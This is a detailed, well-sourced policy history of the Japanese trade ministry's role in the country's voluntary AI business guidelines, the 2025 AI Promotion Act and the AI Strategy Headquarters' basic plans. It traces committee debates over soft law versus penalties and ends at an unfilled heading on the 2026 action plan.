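# METI's role in Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act and the AI Strategy Headquarters

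## METI and Japan's AI rules before the law, 2019 to April 2024

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, the country's first law on artificial intelligence, on 28 May 2025. The Act sets out principles, requires a national AI plan and creates a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers and led by the Prime Minister. It imposes no penalties on companies. By the time it passed, officials at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had spent years writing the government's voluntary AI guidance for companies, at first alone and later with a second ministry.

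### Three government bodies

METI is responsible for industrial policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) covers telecommunications, among other areas, and has run an AI panel, the Conference toward AI Network Society, since October 2016. The Cabinet Office, under the Prime Minister, coordinates the ministries and drafts government-wide strategies.

Ministers described their own roles in written statements for the AI Strategy Council's first meeting in May 2023, which are attached to the minutes (Cabinet Office, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨*, 2023). Yasutoshi Nishimura, then METI minister, wrote mostly about the capacity to build AI. He promised to expand ABCI, a computing facility at a public research institute, and to support private companies, so that Japanese firms could develop their own large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT). MIC's minister, Takeaki Matsumoto,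 wrote about the G7 talks on generative AI that Japan was chairing, the Japanese-language data at MIC's research institute, and teaching the public to use AI. Sanae Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, raised concerns about research standards and leaks of sensitive technology but named no programme or budget of her own.

The Cabinet Office was also short of staff with AI expertise. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, found that only METI and MIC had expertise in AI technology, and that even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office relied on short-term transfers of staff, mostly from those two ministries. Ichikawa blames this arrangement for the government's repeated rewriting of its AI strategy, in 2017, 2019 and 2022. The paper gives no headcount, and Ichikawa is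 not a fully independent source, having sat on the METI panel that worked on the 2024 guidelines. If the description is right, an organisation chart would not fully show METI's influence, because some of the people drafting Cabinet Office documents were METI officials on loan.

### Soft law as METI's answer

In March 2019 the government adopted its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, seven broad principles such as privacy, security and fair competition. They did not specify what companies should do, and the national strategies that followed added little. By Ichikawa's count, 2.5 percent of the sentences in the 2022 AI strategy dealt with governance, compared with 24 percent in the British strategy of 2021. This measure is crude, but it fits the rest of Ichikawa's account, in which METI took the lead once the international debate moved from principles to practice.

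METI favoured soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that carry no legal penalty of their own. Its *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021) sets out the reasoning of an expert group led by Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. The group's members came from companies such as NTT Data, Panasonic and Microsoft Japan, law faculties, law firms and consumer organisations. They concluded that binding requirements on AI across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment", and that Japan should govern AI mainly through soft law, except in some specific areas.

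This approach drew on an idea that another METI study group had called "governance innovation". That group argued that detailed legal duties go out of date faster than legislators can amend them, and that companies hold most of the information needed to supervise a new technology. The law should therefore set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, provided they explain what they have done. The 2021 group added that any binding rule should apply to a use of AI, never to a technique. Face recognition that unlocks a phone is a convenience its owner can decline, but street cameras using the same technique watch people who have made no such choice, so the group thought operational guidelines might be necessary for those cameras. It preferred to leave rules for cars and health care to the bodies already in charge of those sectors.

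The group's case against a general law was weaker than its case for flexibility. It relied on the opinions of industry, which had objected to European plans partly because companies feared having to disclose trade secrets, and on the hope that a Consumer Affairs Agency handbook would better inform the public. Surveys in the same report showed that consumers worried about damage from system errors, and the group took this as a reason for a guideline that would help companies explain themselves.

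The group acknowledged that a company facing no penalty may have too little reason to follow a guideline. It offered only tentative remedies, such as extra points in government procurement for companies that respect the AI principles. It also left open who should compensate the victims of an AI system when nobody can establish whose negligence caused the harm.

The guideline itself followed in January 2022. Officials of METI's Digital Economy Division ran the secretariat for METI's *Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles* (2022), and one of them, Takuya Izumi, was the lead author. The document is not legally binding. It contains 21 "action targets" for companies that develop or operate AI systems, some of which also cover companies that supply data, and the targets form a cycle:

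- The company works out what good and harm its system could do, how the public regards such systems, and how experienced its own staff are.
- It considers whether to set goals of its own, for example a company AI policy.
- It compares each system with those goals, a step METI calls gap analysis. Where a system falls short, staff judge whether the resulting harm is acceptable, given its severity, scope and frequency, and reconsider the system if it is not. People outside the development team must take part.
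- It keeps records, monitors the system in use, has independent staff check the whole process, and starts again as conditions change.

METI added that a gap alone would not be a reason to stop developing a product. A company may also skip assessing its own proficiency, setting goals, publishing information about its AI governance or seeking outside opinions, as long as it is ready to explain why. The explanation goes to customers, shareholders and other stakeholders, and no regulator judges it. One of METI's hypothetical examples is a firm that supplies AI for other companies' internal operations and sees no need to hear from consumers or ethics experts.

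Some large companies used the guidelines. Boston Consulting Group's *令和5年度 デジタル取引環境整備事業* (2024), a report that METI commissioned, describes how NEC scored itself on a five-level scale against each of the 21 targets, and how Panasonic based the first version of its internal ethics checklist on the guidelines. Toshiba consulted them when it set up its own system. The consultants and the ministries picked these firms because they were already active, so the cases show that the guidelines are usable, but not how widely companies used them. Ichikawa thinks such guidance often fails to reach small and medium-sized firms, and that malicious actors will ignore it.

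### A team and a council for generative AI

The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 led the Prime Minister's office to take up AI policy. The AI Strategy Team, a group of officials from several ministries, first met on 24 April 2023 under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The Cabinet Office's minutes, *第１回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023), record a 25-minute meeting on how ministries should handle ChatGPT and on preparations for the G7.

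The AI Strategy Council followed on 11 May. It consisted of eight outside experts and was chaired by Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo. The other members included the head of Sony's research company, the president of the internet company Sakura Internet and a lawyer, Atsushi Okada. Ministers attended, and METI sent its vice-minister. Opinions on regulation varied more than in METI's 2021 report. One expert wanted to use soft law as far as possible, while another argued that well-designed binding rules need not hold back innovation and can make business more predictable. Kishida told the Team to proceed with the work across ministries and the Council to continue discussing the results.

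METI's formal weight in the Team was modest. The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略チーム*, a roster from July 2023, has thirteen members below the team leader:

| Body | Members |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | 4 |
| METI | 2 |
| MIC | 2 |
| Digital Agency, cybersecurity centre, foreign ministry, education ministry, privacy regulator | 1 each |

One of the METI members headed the Research and Development Division, in the bureau for industrial technology and environment. The other was counsellor of the Digital Strategy Office, in the General Affairs Division of the Commerce and Information Policy Bureau, whose officials had written the 2022 guidelines. METI had as many seats as MIC and half as many as the Cabinet Office. But the roster gives each official's current post, not their home ministry, so if Ichikawa is right about the loans of staff, a count of seats probably understates METI's presence. Attendance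 also varied: the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) lists three METI officials and two from MIC at the fifth meeting, on 29 May, where the agenda included the path from AI research to industry.

### Three guidelines become one

On 26 May 2023 the Council issued a Tentative Summary of AI Issues, in which it saw a need to revise the existing guidelines in light of generative AI. Ichikawa writes that in June it instructed MIC and METI to merge their guidelines. METI's *AI Guidelines for Business Ver 1.0 Compiled* (2024) lists the three documents as MIC's 2017 guidelines on AI research and development, MIC's 2019 guidelines on the use of AI, and METI's 2022 governance guidelines.

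Each ministry worked through its own panel. MIC used the Conference toward AI Network Society, led by Osamu Sudo of Chuo University. METI again turned to Watanabe, who chaired its Expert Group on AI Guidelines for Business. It also set up a working group of eleven people, mostly practising lawyers, under the Expert Group. Boston Consulting Group, which helped run METI's side, reports that the working group met three times between September and December 2023 and debated drafts by mailing list, and that weekly meetings with MIC and its contractor kept the two ministries' work consistent. Working group member Hiroki Habuka had contributed to the 2022 guidelines as a METI official before moving to Kyoto University.

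The ministries published a draft in January 2024 and received 3,947 comments in a month, according to MIC's *Result of Solicitation for Opinions on the "(Draft) AI Guidelines for Business"* (2024). The two panels reviewed the results together on 14 March. On 19 April the AI Strategy Council considered the text by circulation rather than in person. The substance of the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *第８回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), is a single sentence approving the draft unchanged. The Council had ordered the guidelines, but the ministries and their panels drafted them. Two of the eight Council members, Okada and the University of Tokyo researcher Arisa Ema, had already worked on the text in METI's groups.

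The AI Guidelines for Business 1.0 has a main part on aims and principles and a much longer appendix on how to put them into practice. MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.0”* (2024) sorts companies by what they do with AI. Developers collect data and train models, providers build the models into systems or services, and business users use those systems or services in their own work. One company can have several roles, and in the appendix's example of software that screens job applications, a single corporate group has all three. The guidelines do not cover people who use AI outside business or data suppliers, though METI had covered data suppliers in 2022.

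Ten principles apply to everyone in scope: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. For companies that deal with the most advanced systems, the guidelines add twelve points from the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 initiative Japan led in 2023. Measures are meant to be proportionate to the size and probability of possible harm. The guidelines remain voluntary, and the ministries have continued to revise them, as in MIC and METI's *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026).

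MIC's two guidelines went into the new document's common principles and its chapters for developers, providers and users. METI's guidelines became the section on building AI governance, which covers how a company's management should organise itself to apply the principles. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of slides by the METI official 飯野 (2024), traces the appendix's practical advice on governance back to the 2022 text, along with case studies of five organisations.

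METI gained a connection to AI safety testing in February 2024, when the government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that METI supervises, though AISI's work concerns many ministries. AISI, a counterpart to the British and American institutes of that name, works on methods for evaluating whether AI systems are safe. It has no power to regulate.

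The incentive problem from 2021 remained when the panels met that March. The meeting record, MIC's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議（第27回）・AIガバナンス検討会（第23回）・AI事業者ガイドライン検討会（第3回） 合同会議 議事概要* (2024), shows that Kyoko Yoshinaga of Keio University reported that businesses found the draft far too demanding, and replied that they could start with whatever they could manage because it was soft law. Shimamura, a member of MIC's panel, objected that a company with high-risk AI could ignore the guidelines, and asked METI for something like the certificates it already gives to firms that digitise well. Hirano, another MIC panel chair, said he had long told foreign audiences that soft law works in Japan, citing voluntary mask-wearing during the pandemic, but that the claim still needed evidence for AI.

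When one member raised rules against deliberate misuse, the METI official Tachibana replied that the government should first determine what existing law covered. From August 2024, a new expert body, the AI Institutional Study Group, handled that question.

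## From voluntary guidelines to a bill, May 2024 to May 2025

On 22 May 2024, a month after approving the AI Guidelines for Business, the AI Strategy Council began discussing whether guidelines were enough. The Cabinet Office presented a paper on how Japan should approach AI rules. According to the Council's minutes, *第9回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2024), Takaichi, the minister for science and technology policy, said her office had prepared by studying foreign laws and ways to get companies in finance, transport and medicine to follow guidelines.

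The Cabinet Office's paper dealt with the developers of high-impact, high-risk AI separately from the companies that provide or use it. Other sections covered false information, intellectual property and AI that people are likely to misuse. It also rejected the idea that innovation and "guardrails" conflict. Cabinet Office slides from the same year compared Japan, which relied on guidelines, with its partners. The European Union was adding soft law to a broad statute. The United States started from voluntary commitments by large developers but used existing law to make some of them report to the government, mainly for national security.

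The experts' final report of 2025 credits the May paper to the AI Strategy Team, which included METI officials. METI may therefore have contributed to it, but the minutes show only the Cabinet Office presenting it.

Council members supported the paper. One wanted to use soft law as far as possible and consider legal rules for high-risk AI, and added that nobody had yet settled what "high-risk" meant. Another asked for incentives for companies alongside soft law.

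A narrow law also had backers in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Its AI project team had called for soft law plus "the minimum necessary hard law" in *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), a white paper of 11 April. In February, members of the team's working group had written *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft on legal governance that described how Europe, the United States and China were moving to regulate the most advanced models. Okada, who co-wrote the draft, was already on the AI Strategy Council. Two other co-authors, the lawyer Keiji Tonomura and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, soon joined the new expert group on AI rules.

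### The Study Group and its four principles

The Council set up that body, the AI Institutional Study Group, in July 2024. Its fourteen members came from outside the ministries and included lawyers, academics, a consumer adviser, and people from Fujitsu, NEC, the telecoms company NTT and software associations. Matsuo chaired both the Council and the group. His deputy in the group was Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI. AISI was linked to METI, but Murakami had come from the insurer Sompo Japan and was not a METI official.

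METI took part on the government side, as did MIC, the Digital Agency and the education ministry. The Cabinet Office's founding paper assigned the secretariat to that office, with other ministries cooperating, and closed the meetings to the public. The published minutes summarise members' comments without naming the speakers, so readers usually cannot tell which expert held which view.

The first meeting took place on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council. Prime Minister Kishida called it the real start of the debate on AI rules, including whether Japan needed a law. The joint minutes, *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), list four principles he gave the experts:

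1. Handle risks and promote innovation together, with guidelines as the base and measures that match the size of the risk.
2. Design rules flexible enough to keep up with changes in technology and business.
3. Make the rules work with those of other countries and follow international guidelines.
4. Ensure that the government itself buys and uses AI properly.

Kishida left open whether there would be a law, but the first principle already assumed that the existing guidelines would stay.

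### What METI asked for

METI submitted a written statement to each of the four meetings at which ministries set out their positions, in May, August and December 2024 and in February 2025. Only the August statement came from the minister, Ken Saito. Parliamentary vice-ministers, who are junior political appointees, signed the others.

Saito wanted Japan to have its own AI. He promised more computing power, training in AI skills, and support for domestic developers through GENIAC, a METI programme for generative AI. He also wanted to balance promoting innovation with "discipline" (規律). For discipline, METI would first spread the AI Guidelines for Business, so that every kind of company could use AI in a way suited to the risk. It would also work with the Digital Agency on how the government buys and uses AI, help AISI develop safety tests that other countries would also recognise, and contribute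 actively to the study of new rules. Much of this repeated, often word for word, what Parliamentary Vice-Minister Taku Ishii had submitted in May.

By December the emphasis had shifted from spreading the guidelines to maintaining them. Parliamentary Vice-Minister Akiyoshi Kato wrote that METI would keep updating them as technology changed and as it learned how companies used them. He promised guidelines on government procurement and use of AI by spring 2025. Parliamentary Vice-Minister Shinji Takeuchi's statement of 4 February 2025 is almost identical to Kato's apart from the dates, although the government had received thousands of public comments in between, many demanding penalties. It repeats the promises to update the guidelines, support AISI and contribute to the detailed design of the new system.

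None of the four statements gives a view on penalties or legal duties for companies. Under "discipline", METI listed guidelines, government purchasing and safety testing. A ministry could support all of these whether it favoured or opposed a strict law, so the statements do not show METI's position on the point that most divided the experts. MIC was a little more open about legislation in its own field. In August its minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, pointed to a new law that required large online platforms to handle removal requests faster, and said MIC would consider further measures against false information, including changes to the rules.

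An earlier discussion leaves the same gap. On 4 April 2024 Chizuru Suga, who headed the Information Economy Division in METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau, joined Matsuo and Murakami in a round table for the magazine *Japan Spotlight*, published as *AIは、人間の敵か味方か？* (2024). When the moderator remarked that Japan seemed reluctant to regulate and asked for the government's view, Suga described the G7 talks and the making of the AI Guidelines for Business, for which METI and MIC had put more than 100 experts on one mailing list. She thought that companies and governments should share what they learn about risks, and that the state should help with guidelines and a platform for exchanging information. She did not discuss penalties or duties. Murakami argued that guidelines suit a fast-moving technology better than statutes do, but presented this as her personal opinion.

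### How far the experts disagreed

Most of the experts who discussed hard law on 2 August wanted little of it, but they disagreed about how much information the state should be able to demand, and from whom.

One member said that new regulation should be restrained for now, then proposed that AI model developers report on how they manage risks, both regularly and when a serious incident occurs. The state would monitor them continuously. Companies that only provide or use AI would stay under existing laws, product standards and the AI Guidelines for Business. The proposal would have given METI's guidelines a lasting role for these companies, but not for model developers.

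Another member who also favoured restraint had explained the guidelines to foreign companies and had the impression that they lost interest once they heard there was no penalty. The same member said that the major companies did follow soft law but, because of this experience, suggested that Japan might need legal force to obtain information, and rewards such as certification or subsidies so that conscientious companies would not lose out.

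Others worried more about the drawbacks of a law. One warned that rules stricter than America's would remove the reason to develop AI in Japan, and suggested a review clause or an expiry date for any rule on risks that nobody could yet foresee. But another member feared that if the government assumed guidelines were enough, it would soon have to start again.

The Study Group then heard fifteen witnesses, none of whom spoke for a ministry, over three meetings in August and September. On 10 September two Japanese AI companies argued for existing law plus soft law, according to the Study Group's minutes, *第3回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024). Naohiro Furukawa of ABEJA said that AI's risk depends on how it is used, so the rules should as well. He considered many disclosure duties pointless because companies had no common method for testing the safety of generative AI, so nobody could compare their results.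 Shuhei Fujimura of Preferred Networks thought that customers would reject unethical AI even without state intervention, and that legislators should step in only where the market failed. He also doubted that a Japanese law could make foreign companies hand over information related to national security. If he was right, the compulsory powers proposed in August would not work on the companies they were meant for.

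Foreign companies gave evidence two days later, and not all of them asked for soft law. According to the minutes of that hearing, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨* (2024), Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan proposed that developers of very high-risk models be required to notify the government. To make this work, the state would license the operators of computing infrastructure, who can see when a customer's training run passes a set amount of computation. Google preferred to fill gaps in existing law, with one central body learning from the regulators of each sector. Meta argued that the developer of an open model should not be liable for harm that others cause with it. NTT wanted soft law first, and binding rules only where actual harm showed a need for them.

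Members drew different conclusions. After the first September hearing, several noted that companies mostly wanted soft law and sector-specific rules. After the second, one said that soft law alone lacked force and that the responsible ministries should monitor compliance and change the law if necessary. Most of the witnesses were companies that would have had to obey any new duty, and members of the public later complained that the government had not heard from the owners of works used to train AI.

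### The draft report and the public response

The draft report went through three meetings on the morning of 26 December 2024. The Study Group met at 8:30 and joined the Council at the Prime Minister's office at 10:00. A new meeting of the ministries concerned followed at 10:40.

At the first meeting, one member argued against starting with penalties, because companies would then focus on the details of each duty. Another thought that having a hard law would make a large difference to foreign companies. Members close to industry cared most about incident reports and wanted any duty to be clear and narrow. One also asked how the new national guidelines proposed in the draft would relate to the AI Guidelines for Business, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes.

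At the second meeting, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Kishida's successor, ordered a bill. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), record that he assigned it to Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, working with the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, and other relevant ministers. Ishiba also announced a headquarters made up of all cabinet ministers. He did not single out METI.

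The public consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January and drew 4,557 comments. The Cabinet Office's summary separates them as follows:

| Source | Comments | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1,868 individuals | 4,217 | Legal rules with penalties, disclosure of training data, action on deepfakes |
| 38 companies and associations | 340 | Light investigations and certification, clear duties, consistency with other countries |

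The consultation's respondents were self-selected, and individuals could comment many times, so the numbers do not measure public opinion. But the experts' report also cites a KPMG survey in which 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation and only 13 percent thought current rules made it safe to use.

The comments most relevant to METI concerned its own guidelines. Amazon and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, asked the government not to duplicate the AI Guidelines for Business. Google wanted the new national guidelines to stay general because METI and MIC had already supplied the detail. The AI Governance Association, a Japanese industry body, pointed out that the business guidelines already contained the G7 commitments on which the government planned to base the new ones. These companies and associations were defending voluntary guidelines they knew,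 partly to avoid further obligations. Some individuals argued instead that penalties were necessary because companies could ignore guidelines.

The secretariat answered most comments by saying it had noted them. It added examples of what the national guidelines might cover, such as steps to reduce harmful outputs and more openness about training data, but did not add penalties. The draft had referred to laws "without regulation", which the AI Governance Association found unclear. The final text refers instead to laws without penalties, the kind of law Japan was about to pass.

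### What the final report settled

The Council and the Study Group approved the final report on 4 February 2025 without objection. The report on the Cabinet Office's website is labelled an interim summary, but the government used it as the basis for the bill.

The experts said that penalties let public authorities compel compliance and make rules more effective, but can hold back the industry. Penalties also make rules hard to change, because legislators need time to define exactly what the penalties cover. The experts thought soft law had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They added that Japanese companies generally take the law seriously and might therefore respond to a new rule by avoiding useful research or services.

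They concluded that legal regulation should be limited to matters that voluntary effort could not be expected to handle. Ministries should use existing laws first, for instance on medical devices and vehicles. A new legal basis was needed mainly for things companies could not do for the government:

- a central body with the authority to ask other ministries for cooperation, and a national strategy;
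- national guidelines in line with the G7 agreements;
- government research into how companies develop and use AI, and investigation of serious incidents, with a basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate.

This was a compromise on the main dispute. The government would obtain information, as several members had wanted, but by asking for cooperation. The report contains neither the regular reporting proposed in August nor Microsoft's notification duty and licences. The experts wrote that a legal duty can influence businesses at home and abroad even without a penalty, but they offered no evidence. Some foreign companies had lost interest in the guidelines on hearing that there was no penalty, and they might react the same way to a law without one.

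Several of METI's stated aims reappear in the report, but other people had asked for each of them too:

| METI's aim | In the final report | Also supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation together with "discipline" | The basic approach | Kishida, the LDP |
| Wider use and regular updates of the AI Guidelines for Business | Recommended | MIC |
| Guidelines for government purchases of AI | Recommended | Kishida, the Digital Agency |
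| A central role for AISI in safety evaluation | AISI to support the new central body | Matsuo |

The wording of the report is better evidence of METI's influence than the overlap, which does not show that METI persuaded anyone. The experts divided companies into developers, providers and users, the roles that METI and MIC had used in the AI Guidelines for Business, and took their definition of generative AI from the same document. They also treated the guidelines as proof that Japan already had general rules for everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, so the law had less need for detailed rules of its own. Google objected that the definitions of the three roles did not match those in most other major jurisdictions, but the experts kept them. METI's earlier work on the guidelines, shared with MIC, therefore shaped the debate regardless of what METI officials said in 2024.

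### The bill

The Cabinet Office, not METI, led the preparation of the bill. Kiuchi presided over the meeting of ministries on 26 December, where the secretariat said that drafting would proceed quickly along the lines of the experts' report. The minutes, *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第1回）議事要旨* (2024), list thirty ordinary members from across the government. METI had one, a senior official of the Commerce and Information Policy Bureau who came as a substitute, and MIC had two. The discussion touched on the G7 agreements and on publicising Japan's approach abroad, but the minutes attribute no remark to METI. As with the AI Strategy Team, the list would not show METI staff on loan.

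Kiuchi told the experts on 4 February that he aimed to submit the bill during the current session of parliament, according to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). At the same meeting, MIC's state minister, Masashi Adachi, responded in writing to companies' question about overlap, saying that MIC intended the AI Guidelines for Business to remain in wide use across all sectors after the new law came in. METI promised updates but did not address the overlap directly. The two ministries issued version 1.1 of the guidelines in March 2025, as Ichikawa records, and parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May.

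## METI's place in the Act and the AI Strategy Headquarters, from June 2025

The AI Promotion Act does not mention METI. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), assigns AI work by name to only one ministry or office, the Cabinet Office. MIC appears once, in the title of another statute. METI's role therefore depends on its minister's seat in the AI Strategy Headquarters and on the budgets and programmes it runs independently of the Act.

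The Act took effect in two stages. Most of it came into force on 4 June 2025, the day of promulgation, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization*. The chapters on the AI Basic Plan and the Headquarters, Articles 18 to 28, were to come into force within three months on a date set by Cabinet Order, which was 1 September. Companies therefore had a duty to cooperate with government AI measures (Article 7) during the summer, before there was a Headquarters to plan those measures.

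### Who holds which power

| Article | Who | Power or task |
|---|---|---|
| 19, 20 | Headquarters | Drafts the AI Basic Plan, promotes its implementation, and plans and coordinates other important AI measures |
| 22 | Prime Minister | Chairs the Headquarters and directs its staff |
| 23 | Chief Cabinet Secretary and AI minister | Assist the Prime Minister as deputies |
| 24 | All other ministers, including METI's | Sit as members |
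| 25 | Headquarters | May request materials, opinions, explanations and other cooperation |
| 26 | Cabinet Office | Handles the Headquarters' affairs |
| 27 | Prime Minister | Is the minister legally responsible for the Headquarters |

Article 24 only sets the Headquarters' membership. It makes the METI minister a member on the same terms as the agriculture minister, with no special tasks and no right to propose or block anything. The Act contains no voting rule, and Article 28 leaves remaining details to Cabinet Order. The Act's supplementary provisions add basic policy on AI and the promotion of AI measures to the Cabinet Office's statutory duties, but they do not amend METI's own statute.

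Under Article 25, the Headquarters can ask METI for information and help. The Act attaches no consequence to a refusal, though a minister would presumably find it awkward to turn down a body that the Prime Minister chairs. The article also covers incorporated administrative agencies, a class of public body that includes the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which hosts AISI. The Headquarters can therefore approach that agency without going through METI. Where it sees a particular need, it may also ask companies and other outsiders to cooperate.

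The Act does not reduce METI's role. It gives the Headquarters no fund of its own, so money for AI programmes still comes through the ministries.

### How a METI proposal enters the AI Basic Plan

METI's work on robots shows how the articles fit together. The first AI Basic Plan includes a commitment to support the early introduction of "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, into business and industry. METI is the only ministry listed beside it. The route to that line had five steps:

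1. **Proposal.** The Headquarters first met on 12 September 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, METI minister Yoji Muto told his colleagues that METI would support the development and export of AI robotics. Minoru Kiuchi, by then AI minister, asked all ministries for proposals for the plan. The Act does not oblige a ministry to offer any, but Article 25 allows the Headquarters to ask.
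2. **Drafting.** Article 20 makes the draft the Headquarters' job, and under Article 26 the Cabinet Office does the staff work. An outline went to the Headquarters' second meeting. Ministries also explained their related measures to a panel of outside experts, as minutes from the Cabinet Office record.
3. **Agreement in the Headquarters.** The full draft went to the third meeting, where the METI minister had a seat under Article 24.
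4. **Cabinet decision.** Article 18 requires the Prime Minister to take the draft to the Cabinet. The METI minister sits there too. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on 23 December 2025.
5. **Publication.** The Prime Minister must then publish the plan without delay.

Any change to the plan has to go through the Cabinet in the same way. The first plan provides for yearly revision for the time being, so METI and every other ministry can seek changes again each year.

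The papers do not prove that the robot measure began as METI's idea. Prime Minister Ishiba and Ryosei Akazawa, then minister for economic and fiscal policy, both called for support for physical AI at the same September meeting. Akazawa argued that such systems could relieve Japan's labour shortage. The government changed a month later, and Akazawa became METI minister under Sanae Takaichi.

The Headquarters' meetings were too short for much negotiation. The first lasted twenty minutes, and thirteen ministers spoke before Ishiba closed it. The fifth, on 10 July 2026, lasted ten minutes, and its minutes contain statements from the Prime Minister and thirteen other ministers and parliamentary vice-ministers. At both meetings, ministers approved the papers as submitted. Ministries must have settled their differences beforehand, probably among officials. The first plan mentions a separate council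 below the Headquarters, where the ministries concerned would work together on the details. METI staff on loan to the Cabinet Office may also have taken part at that stage.

### METI's tasks in the first plan

The plan names the responsible ministries after each measure and marks the lead ministry where several share the work. The draft that the Cabinet Office put to the third meeting contains 62 measures. The Cabinet Office leads or is solely responsible for 33 of them, compared with nine for METI and six for MIC. METI is listed as a participant in another 25. It was therefore involved in more than half of the measures and led about a seventh, although this count gives a skills survey the same weight as a semiconductor programme.

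METI had sole responsibility for five measures. Apart from physical AI, they were:

- helping small and medium-sized companies adopt AI, partly through subsidies;
- developing energy-efficient foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built;
- expanding the capacity of Japanese suppliers of AI infrastructure;
- taking part in international standard-setting for AI.

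METI led four more tasks, on AI chips, helping companies reorganise around AI, a national standard for digital skills, and civil liability when AI causes harm. All but the liability task were largely industrial. METI's 2021 expert group had left part of the liability question open, and the first plan made METI the lead ministry for it, with the justice ministry, MIC, the Consumer Affairs Agency and the Cabinet Office taking part.

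METI had a supporting role in other governance work. The Cabinet Office led the work on national guidelines under Article 13 and the effort to make AISI much larger, and METI took part in both.

Muto's September statement had the same balance. He spoke about GENIAC, data, robotics and foreign talent, but did not mention the AI Guidelines for Business, a regular item in METI's earlier statements. The meeting was brief and every minister had to choose a few points, so the omission is not evidence that METI had lost interest in guidelines.

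### The second plan and the money for Japanese models

Seven months after the first plan, the Headquarters settled the draft of a second, whose main themes were vertical AI and physical AI. Vertical AI means systems built for one field, such as medicine or shipbuilding, using that field's own data. The government reasoned that Japan had fallen behind in investment but had good data from its factories, hospitals and building sites, which vertical AI could collect and robots could later use.

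Takaichi divided the work between two ministers, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of 10 July. She put AI minister Kimi Onoda in charge of working with the ministries concerned to turn sector strategies into concrete measures, and Akazawa in charge of physical AI. He was to build a Japanese development base for it, to support research, mass production and purchases of AI robots, and to set up an international centre for AI robotics.

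Akazawa told the same meeting that a revised robotics strategy aimed for about 10 million robots in use by 2040. He also announced that development would begin that summer on a Japanese multimodal foundation model, which would handle images and sound as well as text and serve as a basis for physical AI.

On 30 June 2026, ten days before the Headquarters settled the second plan, METI selected Noetra, a consortium led by the technology group SoftBank, to receive up to 1 trillion yen over five years, including about 387 billion yen in fiscal 2026. Articles 18 to 28 do not require a ministry to obtain the Headquarters' approval before it awards money, and METI's budget gives it a means of shaping Japanese AI that its seat in the Headquarters does not.

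METI was also funding AI developers well before the Headquarters existed, through GENIAC, a programme that began in February 2024. According to *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (鶴岡, 2025), a set of slides from METI's AI Industry Strategy Office, the programme helps developers obtain computing power, connects them with companies that hold useful data, and arranges for them to exchange know-how. In the slides, METI justifies this by citing Japan's "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own, which reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. METI feared that full dependence on foreign AI would widen the deficit.

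The ministry's duties changed between the two plans, as a comparison with the Cabinet Office's July draft shows:

| Subject | First plan | Draft of the second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing physical AI | METI alone | METI leads |
| Japanese robot makers | No separate measure | METI alone |
| Foundation models | METI alone on energy-efficient models | METI alone on a multimodal model for physical AI |
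| AI chips | METI leads | METI leads |
| Smaller companies | METI alone | METI leads, with MIC |
| Software for preparing and sharing data | No separate measure | METI alone |
| Where to build data centres | No separate measure | METI alone |
| International standards | METI alone | METI alone |
| Liability for harm | METI leads | Cabinet Office leads |

METI gained industrial tasks but lost the lead on liability. The draft gives no reason for the transfer. It may have happened because AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had made liability a problem for many ministries at once. The draft warns that agents make it less clear who is responsible.

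Onoda's and Akazawa's areas overlapped. Akazawa said METI would use GENIAC to support AI for drug discovery, materials and entertainment content, all of which are vertical AI fields. The draft's investment figures also overlap with METI's work. The assumed combined public and private investment by fiscal 2040 is 23.1 trillion yen in vertical AI, 10.5 trillion in physical AI and 68 trillion in related semiconductors, where METI leads the research measure. These figures are expectations for the whole economy, not ministry budgets.

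The same draft also promised to strengthen central coordination across ministries, with a better-staffed secretariat for the Headquarters and a new AI and digital reform team in the Cabinet Secretariat.

### The action plan for the end of 2026

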